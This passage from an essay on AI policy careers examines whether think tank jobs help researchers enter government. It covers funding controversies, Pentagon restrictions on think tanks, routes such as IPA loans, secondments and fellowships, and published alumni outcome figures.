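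Officials answer a junior analyst's emails because of the name of the think tank in her signature, and some will stop if she moves to an organization they have never heard of. 80,000 Hours recommends junior think tank jobs partly because they give people a chance to publish, but she loses that benefit if she ghostwrites for a senior scholar. She still learns the subject and how decisions are made, and she may gain a sponsor who knows how much of the work was hers. But her reputation then depends on that one person's willingness to say so. Someone choosing between two junior jobs should find out whether each employer has named assistants as authors.

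### The dispute over Open Philanthropy

Even an organization with strict rules may not look independent to some of the people it wants to persuade. In October 2023, a Politico investigation described how widely Open Philanthropy's money had spread through AI policy in Washington. Open Philanthropy had given grants to RAND, CSET and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank. Through the Horizon Institute, it was also funding the salaries of fellows in the offices of Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading the majority leader's effort on AI legislation.

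Some critics saw a conflict of interest. Dustin Moskovitz, who provides most of Open Philanthropy's money with his wife, Cari Tuna, had invested in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a stake. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of Congress's ethics office, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from.

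Other critics cared more about the subject matter. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, worried that a focus on human extinction would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and privacy. She also thought a licensing system would protect the few companies able to comply with it.

The organizations rejected the criticism. RAND said its guidelines prevent any funder from influencing its analysis. Matheny sat on the trust that helps oversee Anthropic, but RAND said it had reviewed the position for conflicts and that he had no financial interest in the company. CSET said it had complete discretion over its research and recommendations, and CNAS said it takes no institutional positions. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said the fellowship pursued no policy goals and did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. A spokesman for Open Philanthropy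 denied any financial motive and argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic more than their smaller rivals. Heinrich's and Blumenthal's offices said that the senators made their own decisions. (Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed AI licensing, also had a Horizon fellow.)

Horizon's reply about screening was weakened by a document, last updated in August 2022, in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said it expected no particular worldview. The simplest version of the conflict-of-interest theory doesn't fit the facts very well either. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had publicly opposed licensing that June, while Alstott and Matheny at RAND were recommending it.

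Nobody in the dispute pointed to a research finding that a funder had altered, but a funder that can choose whom to support has little need to alter findings. The Washington Examiner, which is generally critical of this network, notes that donors often back people who already agree with them. So even when no one has told a RAND analyst what to write, an official who dislikes her funder's priorities can reasonably discount her conclusions.

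Some of the unease came from inside RAND. *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (2023), from Politico's DFD newsletter, describes employees who feared that the money had turned RAND into a vehicle for effective altruism. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good using evidence and reasoning, and many of its members worry about catastrophic risks from AI. Alstott had also made suspicion easier by asking the recipients of his licensing plan to keep it and his name off the public internet. RAND said this was because the plan was unfinished.

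### Influence with one party can cost trust with the other

RAND staff then helped the White House with President Biden's executive order on AI. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) quotes RAND's defense that it exists to research critical topics and share that research. The Biden administration evidently found RAND credible, but the same work made Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, suspicious of it.

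In a September 2024 letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), Cruz said the order had adopted all six recommendations from Alstott's Senate testimony, and he linked RAND to AI companies and to what he called censorship of social media. He asked for the names of everyone at RAND who had advised the government on the order, everyone RAND had since hired from the federal government, and everyone whose pay had come partly from another organization. A junior researcher on a grant-funded fellowship could have been on that list without doing anything controversial. In January 2025 Cruz became chairman of the committee, which 80,000 Hours recommends to people who want to work on AI legislation.

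President Trump revoked Biden's order that same month, but the people and organizations in the dispute kept some access to Republicans. By late 2025 Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The Heritage Foundation had also taken Horizon fellows. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, hosted one, and in August 2025 he introduced a bill to give American customers priority in buying advanced AI chips. His office did not say whether the fellow had worked on it. Horizon told the newspaper that its fellows and donors span the ideological spectrum.

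The argument about CSET also continued. In April 2026 the Washington Examiner reported on Buchanan's time in the White House and his part in restricting chip exports to China, a policy Anthropic favored. Buchanan replied that he had followed all legal and ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He added that both Biden and Trump had used the same hiring law to recruit AI experts. In 2025 Moskovitz had moved his stake in Anthropic, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict.

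A newcomer can't easily avoid this association just by picking a different employer. Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* reported that IAPS, one of the newer groups, got its early money from a think tank that Open Philanthropy had funded to study AI governance. The same article mentions an exception, Americans for Responsible Innovation, whose co-founder said he was paying for it himself. But any large donor gives somebody a reason to be suspicious, and an organization without one may not be able to hire many people.

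A link to a political party can limit a person's options in government more than a link to a funder. 80,000 Hours warns that past association with one party, including donations, effectively restricts people to that party for many government roles. Congressional jobs are almost always partisan, and the White House chooses political appointees largely from its own side. The career civil service is much less affected.

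An analyst can pick up a partisan reputation from her colleagues. Most of Biden's top AI staff moved to universities and think tanks after he left office, according to Pirate Wires, and someone who joins one of their teams may look like a Democrat to a Republican office. Likewise, an analyst who starts at Heritage, or who testifies for House Republicans against state AI laws, can expect a Democratic administration to hesitate over her. Neither is necessarily a bad choice, because a reputation for siding with one party is an advantage when that party is in power, and each party will probably hold the White House for part of a career lasting several decades.

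### The Pentagon's restrictions

In July 2025 the Pentagon acted on its distrust of think tanks. It withdrew its speakers from the Aspen Security Forum, a large annual conference, and then halted officials' participation in think tank and research events while it vetted each one (The Hill, *Pentagon halts participation in research, think tank events*). Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department did not want to lend its name and credibility to groups that ran counter to the administration's values. *DOD reviews participation in all think-tank events* (Bertuca, 2025) described the review as vetting for political alignment. *The Pentagon's dramatic divorce from D.C. orthodoxy* (Axios, 2025) saw it as a signal that the Pentagon would treat outside experts with suspicion.

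On September 15, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replaced the suspension with a permanent approval process in a memo on outside engagements. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that the department could refuse any person or organization that had not shown "professionalism", and that it would favor events with broad audiences. The memo also committed the department to trying to engage with institutions that disagree with it, so disagreement doesn't formally disqualify a think tank. But "professionalism" is so vague that the Pentagon could use it to refuse almost anyone.

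Hegseth went further on February 27, 2026, when the Department of War's (the administration's name for the Defense Department) *Aligning Senior Service College Opportunities with American Values* cancelled 93 fellowships for senior officers at 22 institutions, starting the next academic year. Fifteen were at seven Washington think tanks: four at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, two each at Brookings, CNAS, the Atlantic Council, New America and the Council on Foreign Relations, and one at Stimson. Georgetown lost six, though not necessarily at CSET. RAND was not on the list.

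The memo named 21 possible new partners, all of them universities, military colleges or the department's own regional centers. None was an independent think tank. One criterion was "minimal public expressions in opposition of the Department". Parnell (2026), in *Statement by Chief Pentagon Spokesman Sean Parnell*, cited more neutral reasons: rigor, realism and relevance to the military's mission. A think tank that wants officers back might take the criterion about public opposition more seriously than the statement, and soften its criticism.

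These fellowships involved only fifteen officers a year, but they gave researchers unusually good access to likely future senior commanders. An analyst who shared an office with a colonel for a year might have gained a contact for decades. Carrie Lee, who used to teach in the military's senior education system, said in NOTUS's *Hegseth's Turn on Elite Universities Has Confused Service Members* that the Pentagon was cutting itself off from a major source of research just as it was embracing AI.

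The event restrictions were still in force in late November 2026. Officials could not attend the Halifax International Security Forum in Canada, but Senator Rounds did, and he said the Pentagon was asking its people to get permission before taking part in think tank events (ABC News, *US senator says Pentagon restrictions on Canada focus on think tanks*, 2026). He expected no real change from the previous year or year and a half. A new memo that month also limited American personnel's attendance at think tank events with their Canadian counterparts (Slayton, *Pentagon moves to limit social activities with Canadian troops*, 2026).

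Officials still appear at some conferences, but they may now say less to the analysts who go there to learn how officials think. In *What's not being said at the intelligence summit*, Ingber (2026) was struck that speakers at an August 2026 summit barely discussed Russia, China or the war with Iran. At the same event in 2022, the CIA's deputy director had talked about the intentions of Putin and Xi.

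These rules affect public events and fellowships at one department. Pentagon officials can still read think tank reports, and the military presumably still commissions work from RAND's FFRDCs. Other agencies and Congress decide for themselves whom to meet. But for someone who hopes to work on military uses of AI, a think tank is a worse place to meet defense officials than it was in 2024.

### A good report from a distrusted organization

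Suppose a think tank publishes a careful report on Chinese AI chips. Specialists in both parties think the report is right, but the administration distrusts the think tank. An official might believe the report but be unable to invite its author to speak. She might also act on the findings without naming the source.

Distrust of think tanks also varies within the governing party. House Republicans called Bray of the Stimson Center as a witness in September 2025, and his views on state AI laws were useful to the committee. Five months later, Hegseth cancelled Stimson's military fellowship. Even if one department distrusts a think tank, its reports can still reach officials through a sympathetic committee, a state legislature or an allied government.

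The author therefore keeps her expertise and existing relationships, but she will find it harder to form new ones, and an official who wants to hire her may have to explain her employer to a political superior. This is probably worst for junior staff, who have few publications or contacts of their own and depend most on the organization's name. For them the premise can fail even when their work is excellent. An organization the current administration distrusts may regain favor after the next election, but someone on a one-year contract can't wait that long.

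### A technical researcher whom officials already consult

A researcher at a technical alignment nonprofit may have credibility with governments without having worked at a think tank. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the main method of training chatbots from human feedback, founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. In 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a new government body for testing AI. Malo Bourgon, the chief executive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, another alignment nonprofit, took part in a Senate forum on AI risk in December 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal whose standing came from his research, took part in the Senate's Oversight of AI hearings.

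All three were already prominent, so their cases are weak evidence of how officials treat an unknown alignment researcher. But they do refute the claim that officials never take people from technical nonprofits seriously. On technical questions, officials may prefer someone who has run the experiments to someone who has only read about them.

Technical standing did not protect Christiano from political attack. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington*, a hostile opinion piece, treated both the AI Safety Institute and RAND's part in Biden's executive order as signs of a single movement. Moving from an alignment nonprofit to RAND would not have spared him, since the piece attacked RAND for taking Open Philanthropy's money.

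A think tank job would add little to the recognized expertise of a researcher like this, and could reduce it if she stopped doing technical work. She might gain contacts outside the few offices that already call her. The largest gap in her credibility is probably knowledge of procedure, such as which agency can require a test and what evidence it needs to defend the requirement. A think tank could teach her some of this, but a temporary post in the agency that asks for her advice would probably teach her more.

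## The ways people move from a think tank into government

In the United States, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows federal agencies to temporarily borrow staff from universities and some nonprofits. A researcher can also enter government through a political appointment, the competitive civil service or a job in Congress. In the UK, she may be able to go on secondment. Only the competitive civil service normally leads to a permanent job. Borrowed staff go back to their employers, and political appointees usually leave with the president who chose them.

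### Loans under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act

A loan starts with a manager in a federal agency who wants a particular person. According to OPM's *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, a loan has to benefit both organizations, and agencies should not arrange it to suit the employee. An analyst at CSET therefore can't apply for a loan as she would for an advertised job. Somebody in the agency has to know her work and ask for her, or her director has to suggest it. The agency, the employer and the analyst sign a written agreement on her duties, pay and dates. OPM doesn't have to approve it, and the agency can skip the traditional hiring process. According to the Partnership for Public Service's *Intergovernmental Personnel Act Hiring and Placement*, agencies typically use these loans to get technical expertise or help with urgent policy priorities.

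The analyst's employer has to be eligible. CSET qualifies because it is part of a university, and RAND's FFRDCs qualify if they are on a list that the National Science Foundation keeps. eCFR's *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* requires any other nonprofit to be certified by a federal agency. One of the nonprofit's principal functions must be to provide research, advice or similar services to governments or universities "concerned with public management". Other agencies can accept an existing certification. An independent think tank such as IAPS could plausibly qualify, although AI policy is not an obvious case of public management.

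The analyst herself must have spent at least 90 days in what the regulation calls a career position. OPM excludes students who work as research assistants or in similar temporary jobs. GovAI's summer 2027 fellowship lasts less than 90 days, so an agency couldn't borrow one of its fellows even if a fellowship counted as a career position. It is also doubtful that one-year visiting posts qualify. Loans are therefore mainly for regular staff, who are a minority of the people who pass through GovAI or IAPS each year.

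A loan can take two forms. On a detail, the analyst stays on her employer's payroll, and the agency may reimburse some or all of the cost. If she fills an established federal job and earns less than its minimum salary, the agency has to make up the difference. On an appointment, she becomes a federal employee for the length of the loan without competing for the job. Either form can be part-time and last up to two years, and the agency can extend it for two more. After four continuous years, she has to spend at least 12 months back with her employer before another loan. One office at the GSA, the agency that handles much of the government's property and purchasing, borrows people for six months to four years.

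A think tank with a generous grant can lend an agency an analyst for free. This appeals to an office with no budget for a new post, but it resembles the privately funded congressional fellowships that critics of Open Philanthropy objected to. Under federal conflict-of-interest law, the analyst can't take part in a matter in which she or her home employer has a financial interest, so someone from CSET could not help decide on a grant to Georgetown.

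Borrowed staff also have less authority and security than permanent officials. They can lead a project and assign work, but they can't rate or discipline federal employees. Either organization can end the loan at any time, and it ends automatically if the borrowed employee stops working for the original employer. A researcher whose grant runs out during the loan could lose both jobs at once.

OPM tells agencies not to offer permanent appointments to people on loan, because the program is not meant for career changes. The regulation contains no such ban, and someone on loan could presumably apply for an advertised vacancy later, but would have to compete for it. Ben Buchanan's move from CSET to the White House, with the government reimbursing Georgetown, shows how much influence someone on loan can have. His case is weak evidence that a junior analyst could get a loan, though, because the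 official who brought him in had been his director. OPM also complains that agencies don't use the program enough, so many managers may never think of it.

### GovAI's secondments and Jade Leung

British secondments work similarly. The department and the home employer agree on the duties, the dates and who pays the salary, and the researcher normally remains an employee of the home organization. GovAI supports secondments for Research Scholars who want direct policy experience. In 2025 it increased the number of staff on secondment, some part-time. Hosts included the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which leads on AI policy in the British government, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental organization in Paris. At the OECD, two people from GovAI supported a unit that studies long-term trends. Researchers there learn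 about international policy but little about how British ministers make decisions.

A Research Scholar's secondment has to fit within her 12-month contract unless GovAI extends it. A scholar who spends six months at DSIT has only six months left to work on the publications that might get her the next job. That is probably worth it for someone who already knows she wants to be a civil servant.

British law requires departments to choose civil servants on merit after fair and open competition. The rules allow exceptions for temporary arrangements such as secondments, but a secondee who wants to stay permanently normally has to apply for an advertised job. She would at least know the department and what its interviewers look for. In 2025, some of GovAI's scholars moved to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a part of DSIT that tests advanced AI systems, but it isn't clear whether any of them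 had gone on secondment first.

The most prominent person to go from GovAI into the British government is Jade Leung. According to GovAI's *Team*, she helped to found and lead GovAI, later worked for OpenAI, and is now AISI's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. Her career shows that someone who started in AI governance research can reach one of the most senior AI jobs in a government. But she worked at OpenAI in between, and AISI, which tests companies' models, has good reason to want someone who has worked at an AI company. AISI was also a new organization with senior posts to fill. Her case alone doesn't show how much GovAI contributed, and it is weak evidence of what a three-month fellow can expect, because she helped to found the organization.

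### Political appointments

The White House chooses political appointees, who are paid by the government and serve as long as the president wants them. The most senior also need Senate approval, but the majority do not. 80,000 Hours considers these jobs more influential than civil service posts because appointees set an agency's direction, while civil servants mostly carry out existing policy. Appointees almost always need ties to the president's party. White House jobs are especially hard to get and often go to people with long-standing relationships in government or a long record in the subject.

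To get a political appointment, a researcher has to become known to the people who staff an administration, typically by publishing, advising a campaign or working for someone who later gets a senior post. Think tanks help researchers become known, and they give appointees somewhere to work when their party is out of power. An appointee who wants to stay on as a career official generally has to compete for a permanent job, and OPM reviews such moves to stop presidents from filling the civil service with their supporters.

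Jason Matheny's move from CSET to the White House was partly a return to government, since he had directed IARPA from 2015 to 2018. CSET may well have helped, because it gave him two years to build a staff and a public record on AI policy. His case is better evidence that a university center can keep a former official close to policy between government jobs than that it can help an outsider become an official.

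Dean Ball's career fits the usual advice more closely. He had spent most of it at think tanks, and in early 2025 he was a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University, and wrote a newsletter on AI policy. In April 2025 he joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy as a senior policy adviser, where he helped draft the administration's AI Action Plan, published in July. He left in August and joined another think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation.

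Ball had no earlier career as a federal official, so his move shows that a think tank researcher can go directly into the White House and influence a major document within months. He stayed in government for less than five months, and a count of people who ever entered public service would not distinguish him from someone who stayed for 30 years. His views suited a Republican administration that wanted light regulation. His newsletter may have mattered as much as his employer, and a writer with a different day job might have reached the same readers. He was also much more senior than a research assistant.

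### The competitive civil service

Competitive hiring is open to any eligible citizen and usually leads to the most secure job. The agency pays the salary, and a permanent appointment has no end date, although new employees serve a trial period. Think tank research can count as relevant experience and may help an applicant qualify for a higher grade, but it gives her no legal priority. Many veterans do get preference, so a well-qualified analyst can lose a place to a veteran who also meets the requirements.

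80,000 Hours generally advises against a low-level civil service job as a first step toward influence on AI policy, because it takes so long to reach a senior role. It is more positive about the civil service for people who already have expertise and a reputation from elsewhere. The best reason to work at a think tank before applying to an agency is probably that a few years of research might let someone start several grades higher. But civil servants get promoted during those years too, so anyone choosing between the two has to compare the grade they could enter at later with the grade they would have reached by then.

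In January 2025 President Trump froze hiring for most federal civilian jobs. He extended the freeze twice and replaced it in October with a system in which committees of senior officials approve new hires. The freeze exempted immigration enforcement, national security and public safety. The White House could also still choose its own appointees, and Ball started work while the freeze was in force.

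Permanent jobs in policy have also become less secure. In February 2026 OPM finalized a rule creating Schedule Policy/Career, a category for career officials who influence policy. People in it have much weaker protection against dismissal than other civil servants. According to PolitiFact, the rule was due to take effect on March 9, and opponents planned to continue their legal fight. AI policy jobs are the sort that the government might put in this category, so an analyst who gives up a renewable think tank contract for the security of the civil service has reason to check which category her new job is in.

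### The end of the Presidential Management Fellows program

For decades, the Presidential Management Fellows program was one of the best-known ways for people with advanced degrees to start a federal career. Fellows worked in an agency for two years, and the agency could then make them permanent employees without another hiring competition. The program suited young researchers unusually well because it combined training with a route to a permanent job.

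On February 19, 2025, Trump ordered an end to the program. Hundreds of fellows lost their jobs or went on administrative leave, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune (2025). OPM later shortened the program to one year for the remaining fellows, so that those who had completed a year and met the other requirements could convert and the program could close.

80,000 Hours still recommends the program in its guide to AI policy research, so readers may want to check whether the programs in such guides still exist. The program's closure strengthens the case for think tanks in one way, because graduates who would have applied for the federal fellowship now have fewer alternatives. But it also removed a way to move from a think tank into government a year or two after graduate school.

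### Tech Force and other technology programs

The administration has since opened new programs for technologists. The largest is Tech Force, which OPM launched in December 2025 to bring early-career technology workers into agencies for two years. OPM reviews applicants centrally and offers them to agencies so that each agency doesn't have to run its own search. The target for the first cohort was 1,000 people.

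Tech Force started slowly. FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) reports that agencies had hired about 200 people by May 2026 but only 10 had started work, and that the number at work rose to about 60 in June and about 500 by mid-November, half the target. The Department of Energy's chief information officer complained that onboarding took a long time even after Tech Force had found the candidates. A GSA official wrote in a post that veterans' preference had made hiring difficult, and the agency then temporarily put him on leave. OPM still expects to reach 1,000.

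Kupor, OPM's director, plans to add Tech Force tracks for particular departments (Robles, 2026, *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks*). NASA got one in March 2026. The Pentagon, which had by then restricted its officials' contact with think tanks, started a branch called War Force in June (Graham, 2026, *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent*). The US Digital Corps, an older program for early-career technologists, also survived the cuts and graduated its largest class so far in July (Robles, 2026, *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*).

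These programs mainly help people who can build software or work with data. A machine learning engineer at CSET might be a strong candidate for Tech Force, but an analyst who writes about export controls probably isn't. The two-year limit is another drawback. A House bill would give federal technology fellows a faster path to permanent jobs (Newhouse, 2026, *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*). Its sponsor introduced it in November 2026, so it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January unless both chambers pass it first. Until such a law passes, a Tech Force engineer who wants to stay in government has to find a permanent job on her own.

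### Jobs in Congress

Congress has no central hiring process. Each member's office hires and pays its own staff, who handle everything from constituents' mail to legislation, and each committee hires and pays specialists in the subjects it covers. Staff can stay for years, but only while their boss wants them and remains in office. 80,000 Hours describes a common path in which someone starts with a member who is active on AI and later moves to a committee, where staff do more of the drafting.

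Few of these jobs are only about AI. In most congressional offices, a staffer handles AI along with several other subjects, so an AI specialist may have to spend much of her week on other things. In October 2026, however, Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, advertised for an AI fellow to join his personal staff when the new Congress begins in January. According to Irwin (2026), in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran’s office a sign*, this appeared to be the first time a House member had directly recruited someone to work only on AI. Moran wanted experience in AI, policy research or national security, which many think tank analysts have.

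Committee staff supply most of Congress's technical knowledge, and the majority party hires most of them. Democrats won the November 2026 midterms, so they will choose most of the House's few AI experts. This opens jobs for Democratic-leaning analysts and will probably push some Republican staff out of Congress, perhaps into think tanks.

### The Horizon Fellowship

On all these routes, newcomers need contacts and some knowledge of government before anyone will hire them. Horizon tries to solve this problem by selecting people with expertise in AI, biotechnology or other emerging technologies, training them, introducing them to possible hosts and paying them. The host directs their work. Applicants choose a track in the executive branch, Congress or think tanks.

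Lane-Rwabukwisi describes the stages of Horizon's 2027 program. Applicants answer written questions, take a short paid work test, have interviews and provide references. Successful applicants train remotely and part-time from January to March, learning how the federal government works and how to write policy memos. They then spend a weekend in Washington meeting people in the field. In April and May they decide which hosts to approach. Horizon helps with introductions and interview preparation, and most participants get more than one offer.

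Horizon also divides people by experience. Junior fellows typically have less than three years of full-time work and no PhD, and get a base salary of $78,000 for six months. Fellows have at least three years of relevant work or a PhD, and get $130,000 for a year. Senior fellows, a new level for 2027, typically have 12 or more years of work experience and get at least $190,000. Everyone also receives $17,000 toward benefits and $3,000 for professional development. A second term is possible.

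Horizon's junior fellows can work only at think tanks. The same rule applied a year earlier, when the junior track was formally part of the think tank track, according to the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* listing. A 23-year-old who wants to work for a Senate committee therefore can't get there directly through Horizon. She can take the middle route by starting at a think tank and trying to move to Congress later, but she would still need to win a government job or another fellowship. The rule suggests that Horizon, which has more experience of these placements than almost anyone, thinks people need some experience before they are useful in a government office. It doesn't show that six months at a think tank is enough experience.

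Brian O'Neil's fellowship combined a think tank placement with a government one. He had worked at several biotechnology startups before taking a master's degree in biological threats, and he was due to start in June 2025 at the Council on Strategic Risks, a security think tank, before moving to the executive branch. Georgetown University's *Horizon Fellow Brian O’Neil (’25) Enters the Policy World* quotes him describing public service as his long-term goal. His case shows that a think tank can be a useful place to begin, or perhaps just to wait, before a government placement. But his case can't show that working at the think tank made the government placement more likely, because both were planned from the start. The university published the profile before he started, so it records only the plan.

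Horizon's funding pays for a fellow to work in a government office, but it doesn't make her a permanent employee. A congressional office can hire her directly if it has the money and a vacancy. A federal agency usually has to use an ordinary hiring route, so a fellow there who wants to stay may have to compete with other applicants for an advertised job.

In the summer of 2026 Horizon added a quicker program, the AI Rapid Response Fellowship, for full-time work on AI security in the executive branch. Pay ranged from $170,000 to more than $200,000 for people who typically had two to six or more years of relevant experience, and was at least $250,000 for senior fellows, according to Ogar (2026), in *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)*. Horizon wanted people who could contribute from their first day, and encouraged applications from those who had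 already worked in government. The program is a good opportunity for an established RAND analyst or a former official, but a recent graduate would have little chance of getting in.

### Citizenship

Most federal jobs require U.S. citizenship. But according to Go Government, a site on federal careers, an agency can sometimes hire a non-citizen for a job outside the competitive service, or when it can't find a qualified citizen.

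According to U.S. Courts guidance, a separate restriction generally prevents the federal government from paying an employee in the continental United States unless she is a citizen or national, or belongs to one of a few groups of non-citizens seeking citizenship. A permanent resident (green card holder) can qualify but must apply for citizenship soon after becoming eligible. Someone on a temporary work visa generally can't qualify.

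Congress is somewhat more open to non-citizens. Its offices can take permanent residents, and sometimes people with temporary visas if someone else pays them, but an office may prefer or require citizens. Horizon accepts non-citizens who don't need a visa sponsor, although executive branch offices hesitate to host them. The Rapid Response Fellowship requires citizenship. A Canadian analyst at CSET may therefore have to work at a think tank instead of in government for many years, even if she would prefer government.

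The UK is more flexible about nationality. Many civil service jobs are open to Irish citizens and to Commonwealth citizens with the right to work, including Australians, Canadians and Indians. Some national security posts are open only to British citizens, and security vetting usually requires several years' UK residence. GovAI can sponsor a visa for a researcher from Brazil, but that doesn't make her eligible for a permanent job at DSIT.

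### Security clearances

Federal employees and private contractors can both hold a security clearance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023), but a clearance doesn't by itself entitle the holder to see any particular document. People can't apply for a clearance on their own. An agency or contractor that needs them for classified work has to start the process, often after a conditional job offer.

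An analyst at CSET who does only unclassified work can't get a clearance in advance to make herself easier to hire. An analyst at a RAND FFRDC may get one through her job, which can save her months if she later moves to a defense or intelligence agency. For this reason, Horizon preferred people with a current or past clearance for its Rapid Response Fellowship. Applicants should also think about the background investigation well before they need it. 80,000 Hours warns that current illegal drug use is generally disqualifying, including marijuana use in states that have legalized it, and that past use can complicate an application.

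## How often think tank researchers enter government

People have moved from think tanks into government by all of these routes. The third premise, that a think tank job is a stepping stone, rests on a difference between two chances:

effect = (chance of entering public service after the job) − (the same person's chance without the job)

In an invented example, 40 percent of a think tank's alumni enter government, as do 30 percent of comparable people who never worked there. Working at the think tank then raises the chance of entering government by 10 percentage points, not 40.

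The 10 points are a net figure. The job might have helped 10 people in every 100 enter government and held nobody back, or it might have helped 25 and kept 15 others at think tanks who would otherwise have joined the civil service. If 45 percent of the comparable people had entered government, the effect would be minus 5 points, meaning that the job on balance kept people out of government.

Nobody can observe what the same person would have done without the think tank job, so researchers have to estimate it from other people, and a poor comparison group can easily produce the wrong answer. For example, if 40 percent of a think tank's alumni enter government and only 5 percent of all policy graduates do, the gap is 35 points. But if the think tank hired people who already had a 30 percent chance of entering government, 25 of those points come from selection and only 10 from the job.

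A year into a three-year contract, an analyst is still at the think tank, while someone who applied directly to an agency at the same time may already work there.

### CSET's count, and the lack of one from RAND

After its first three years, CSET reported that 19 former staff and students had moved into public service. That was 11 percent of the 95 staff and 78 students it had employed by then.

That percentage understates the share of departing people who entered public service, because it counts many who had not left. CSET still had 53 full-time staff, so at most 120 people had left, 42 of them staff and 78 students. At least 16 percent of those who left had therefore entered public service. CSET doesn't say how many of the 19 were students. The rate for departing staff was about 45 percent if none were, and much lower if most were.

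The count also covers a period that was unusually good for moving into government. A new administration took office in January 2021, and CSET's founding director, who knew the center's staff, joined the White House soon afterwards. A count for 2025, when the government froze most civilian hiring, might be much lower.

Staff profiles in the same report show that these moves are hard to classify. Cindy Martinez had advised senior officials at the Department of Homeland Security before she worked at CSET as a graduate student and then joined the Pentagon's AI center. She might well have returned to government anyway. Saif Khan, a former technology lawyer, was on loan to the National Security Council. Tina Huang served in a congressional office through a CSET program and then took a job at Stanford, so she counts as having worked in public service but not as having stayed.

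CSET has more reason than most think tanks to count how many of its researchers enter government. Preparing its staff for careers in policymaking was one of its two original goals, and it still describes itself as a launchpad for future decision-makers. Employees nearing the end of their time there can be considered for a Public Service Fellowship, a year in a federal agency on loan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. The fellowship is a more regular way into an agency than waiting for an official to ask for them. But CSET's annual report for its fifth year (CSET, 2023) gives figures for briefings, testimonies and new colleagues, and none for alumni in public service.

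RAND does not seem to publish a count either. A count would be useful because RAND has decades of former staff, and some of them held clearances and worked on questions that government sponsors had chosen. If a think tank job helps people enter government anywhere, it should do so at RAND.

Other organizations publish names instead of numbers. The Belfer Center, a policy center at Harvard, listed alumni who had joined the Biden administration, including Sasha Baker, a former senior fellow whom Biden nominated for a senior Pentagon post. Readers can't calculate a rate from such a list without the total number of alumni.

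ERA's *Alumni outcomes* also shows only alumni the organization chose to include. ERA, a research fellowship in Cambridge, England, has supported more than 200 fellows, and the page names 27 of them. Four are listed at the British or American government's AI institute, which is 15 percent of those named but only about 2 percent of all fellows. The true share could be higher than 2 percent because the page may leave out other fellows who joined the institutes. At least ten of the 27 are listed at policy research organizations, including GovAI and RAND. The list is partly out of date, since it places Claire Dennis at GovAI while her profile higher on the page says she now works at Microsoft.

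### GovAI's 60 percent and Horizon's 90 percent

About 60 percent of GovAI's alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after their fellowship. Most of the others are in graduate school, temporary roles or other fields, including technical AI safety. The 60 percent includes jobs outside government. Some of the 2025 fellows went to the UK AI Security Institute, and others to think tanks such as the Foundation for American Innovation or to companies such as Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

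The figure may also leave out some people in public service. GovAI counts temporary roles separately, so an alumna halfway through a one-year placement in a Senate office might not be among the 60 percent with longer-term jobs. If a quarter of that 60 percent worked for governments, they would make up 15 percent of all alumni, and if half did, 30 percent. GovAI could probably work out the real number now that it has built its first full database of alumni careers.

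Horizon's figure is higher but covers a wider category of jobs. Lane-Rwabukwisi reports that over 90 percent of its alumni moved into full-time roles "in policy and government" after their fellowship. Horizon's call for applications from the year before, reposted by the job site Rise, lists CSET among the organizations that had hosted fellows. Because think tank jobs are policy jobs, a fellow who stayed at CSET after being placed there would presumably count towards the 90 percent without ever having worked in government. The three alumni employers that Horizon names, including the State Department, are all public bodies, so someone reading quickly could easily mistake the 90 percent for the share who entered government.

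The number would be far more informative if Horizon published it separately for each track. If fellows placed in think tanks later entered government nearly as often as fellows placed in Congress, that would be some evidence in favor of the think tank route. It would not be proof, because applicants choose their track, and those most eager to work in government probably avoid think tanks. The later careers of junior fellows would be especially informative, because junior fellows have to start at a think tank and so don't choose their track.

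### What the profiles of 647 fellows show

The widest set of career records draws on the LinkedIn profiles of 647 alumni and current participants of nine fellowships in AI safety and governance, including GovAI, IAPS, ERA and MATS. MATS, a large program for technical alignment research, accounts for 218 of them, GovAI for 118 and IAPS for only 12.

According to a preliminary analysis of these records, about 80 percent of alumni still work in AI safety, broadly defined, and most of those work for nonprofits. There is no published figure for government, but this means that fewer than 40 percent of alumni can be doing AI safety work there. The actual share must be lower, since some alumni do this work at companies and universities. About 4.5 percent of the fellows worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams.

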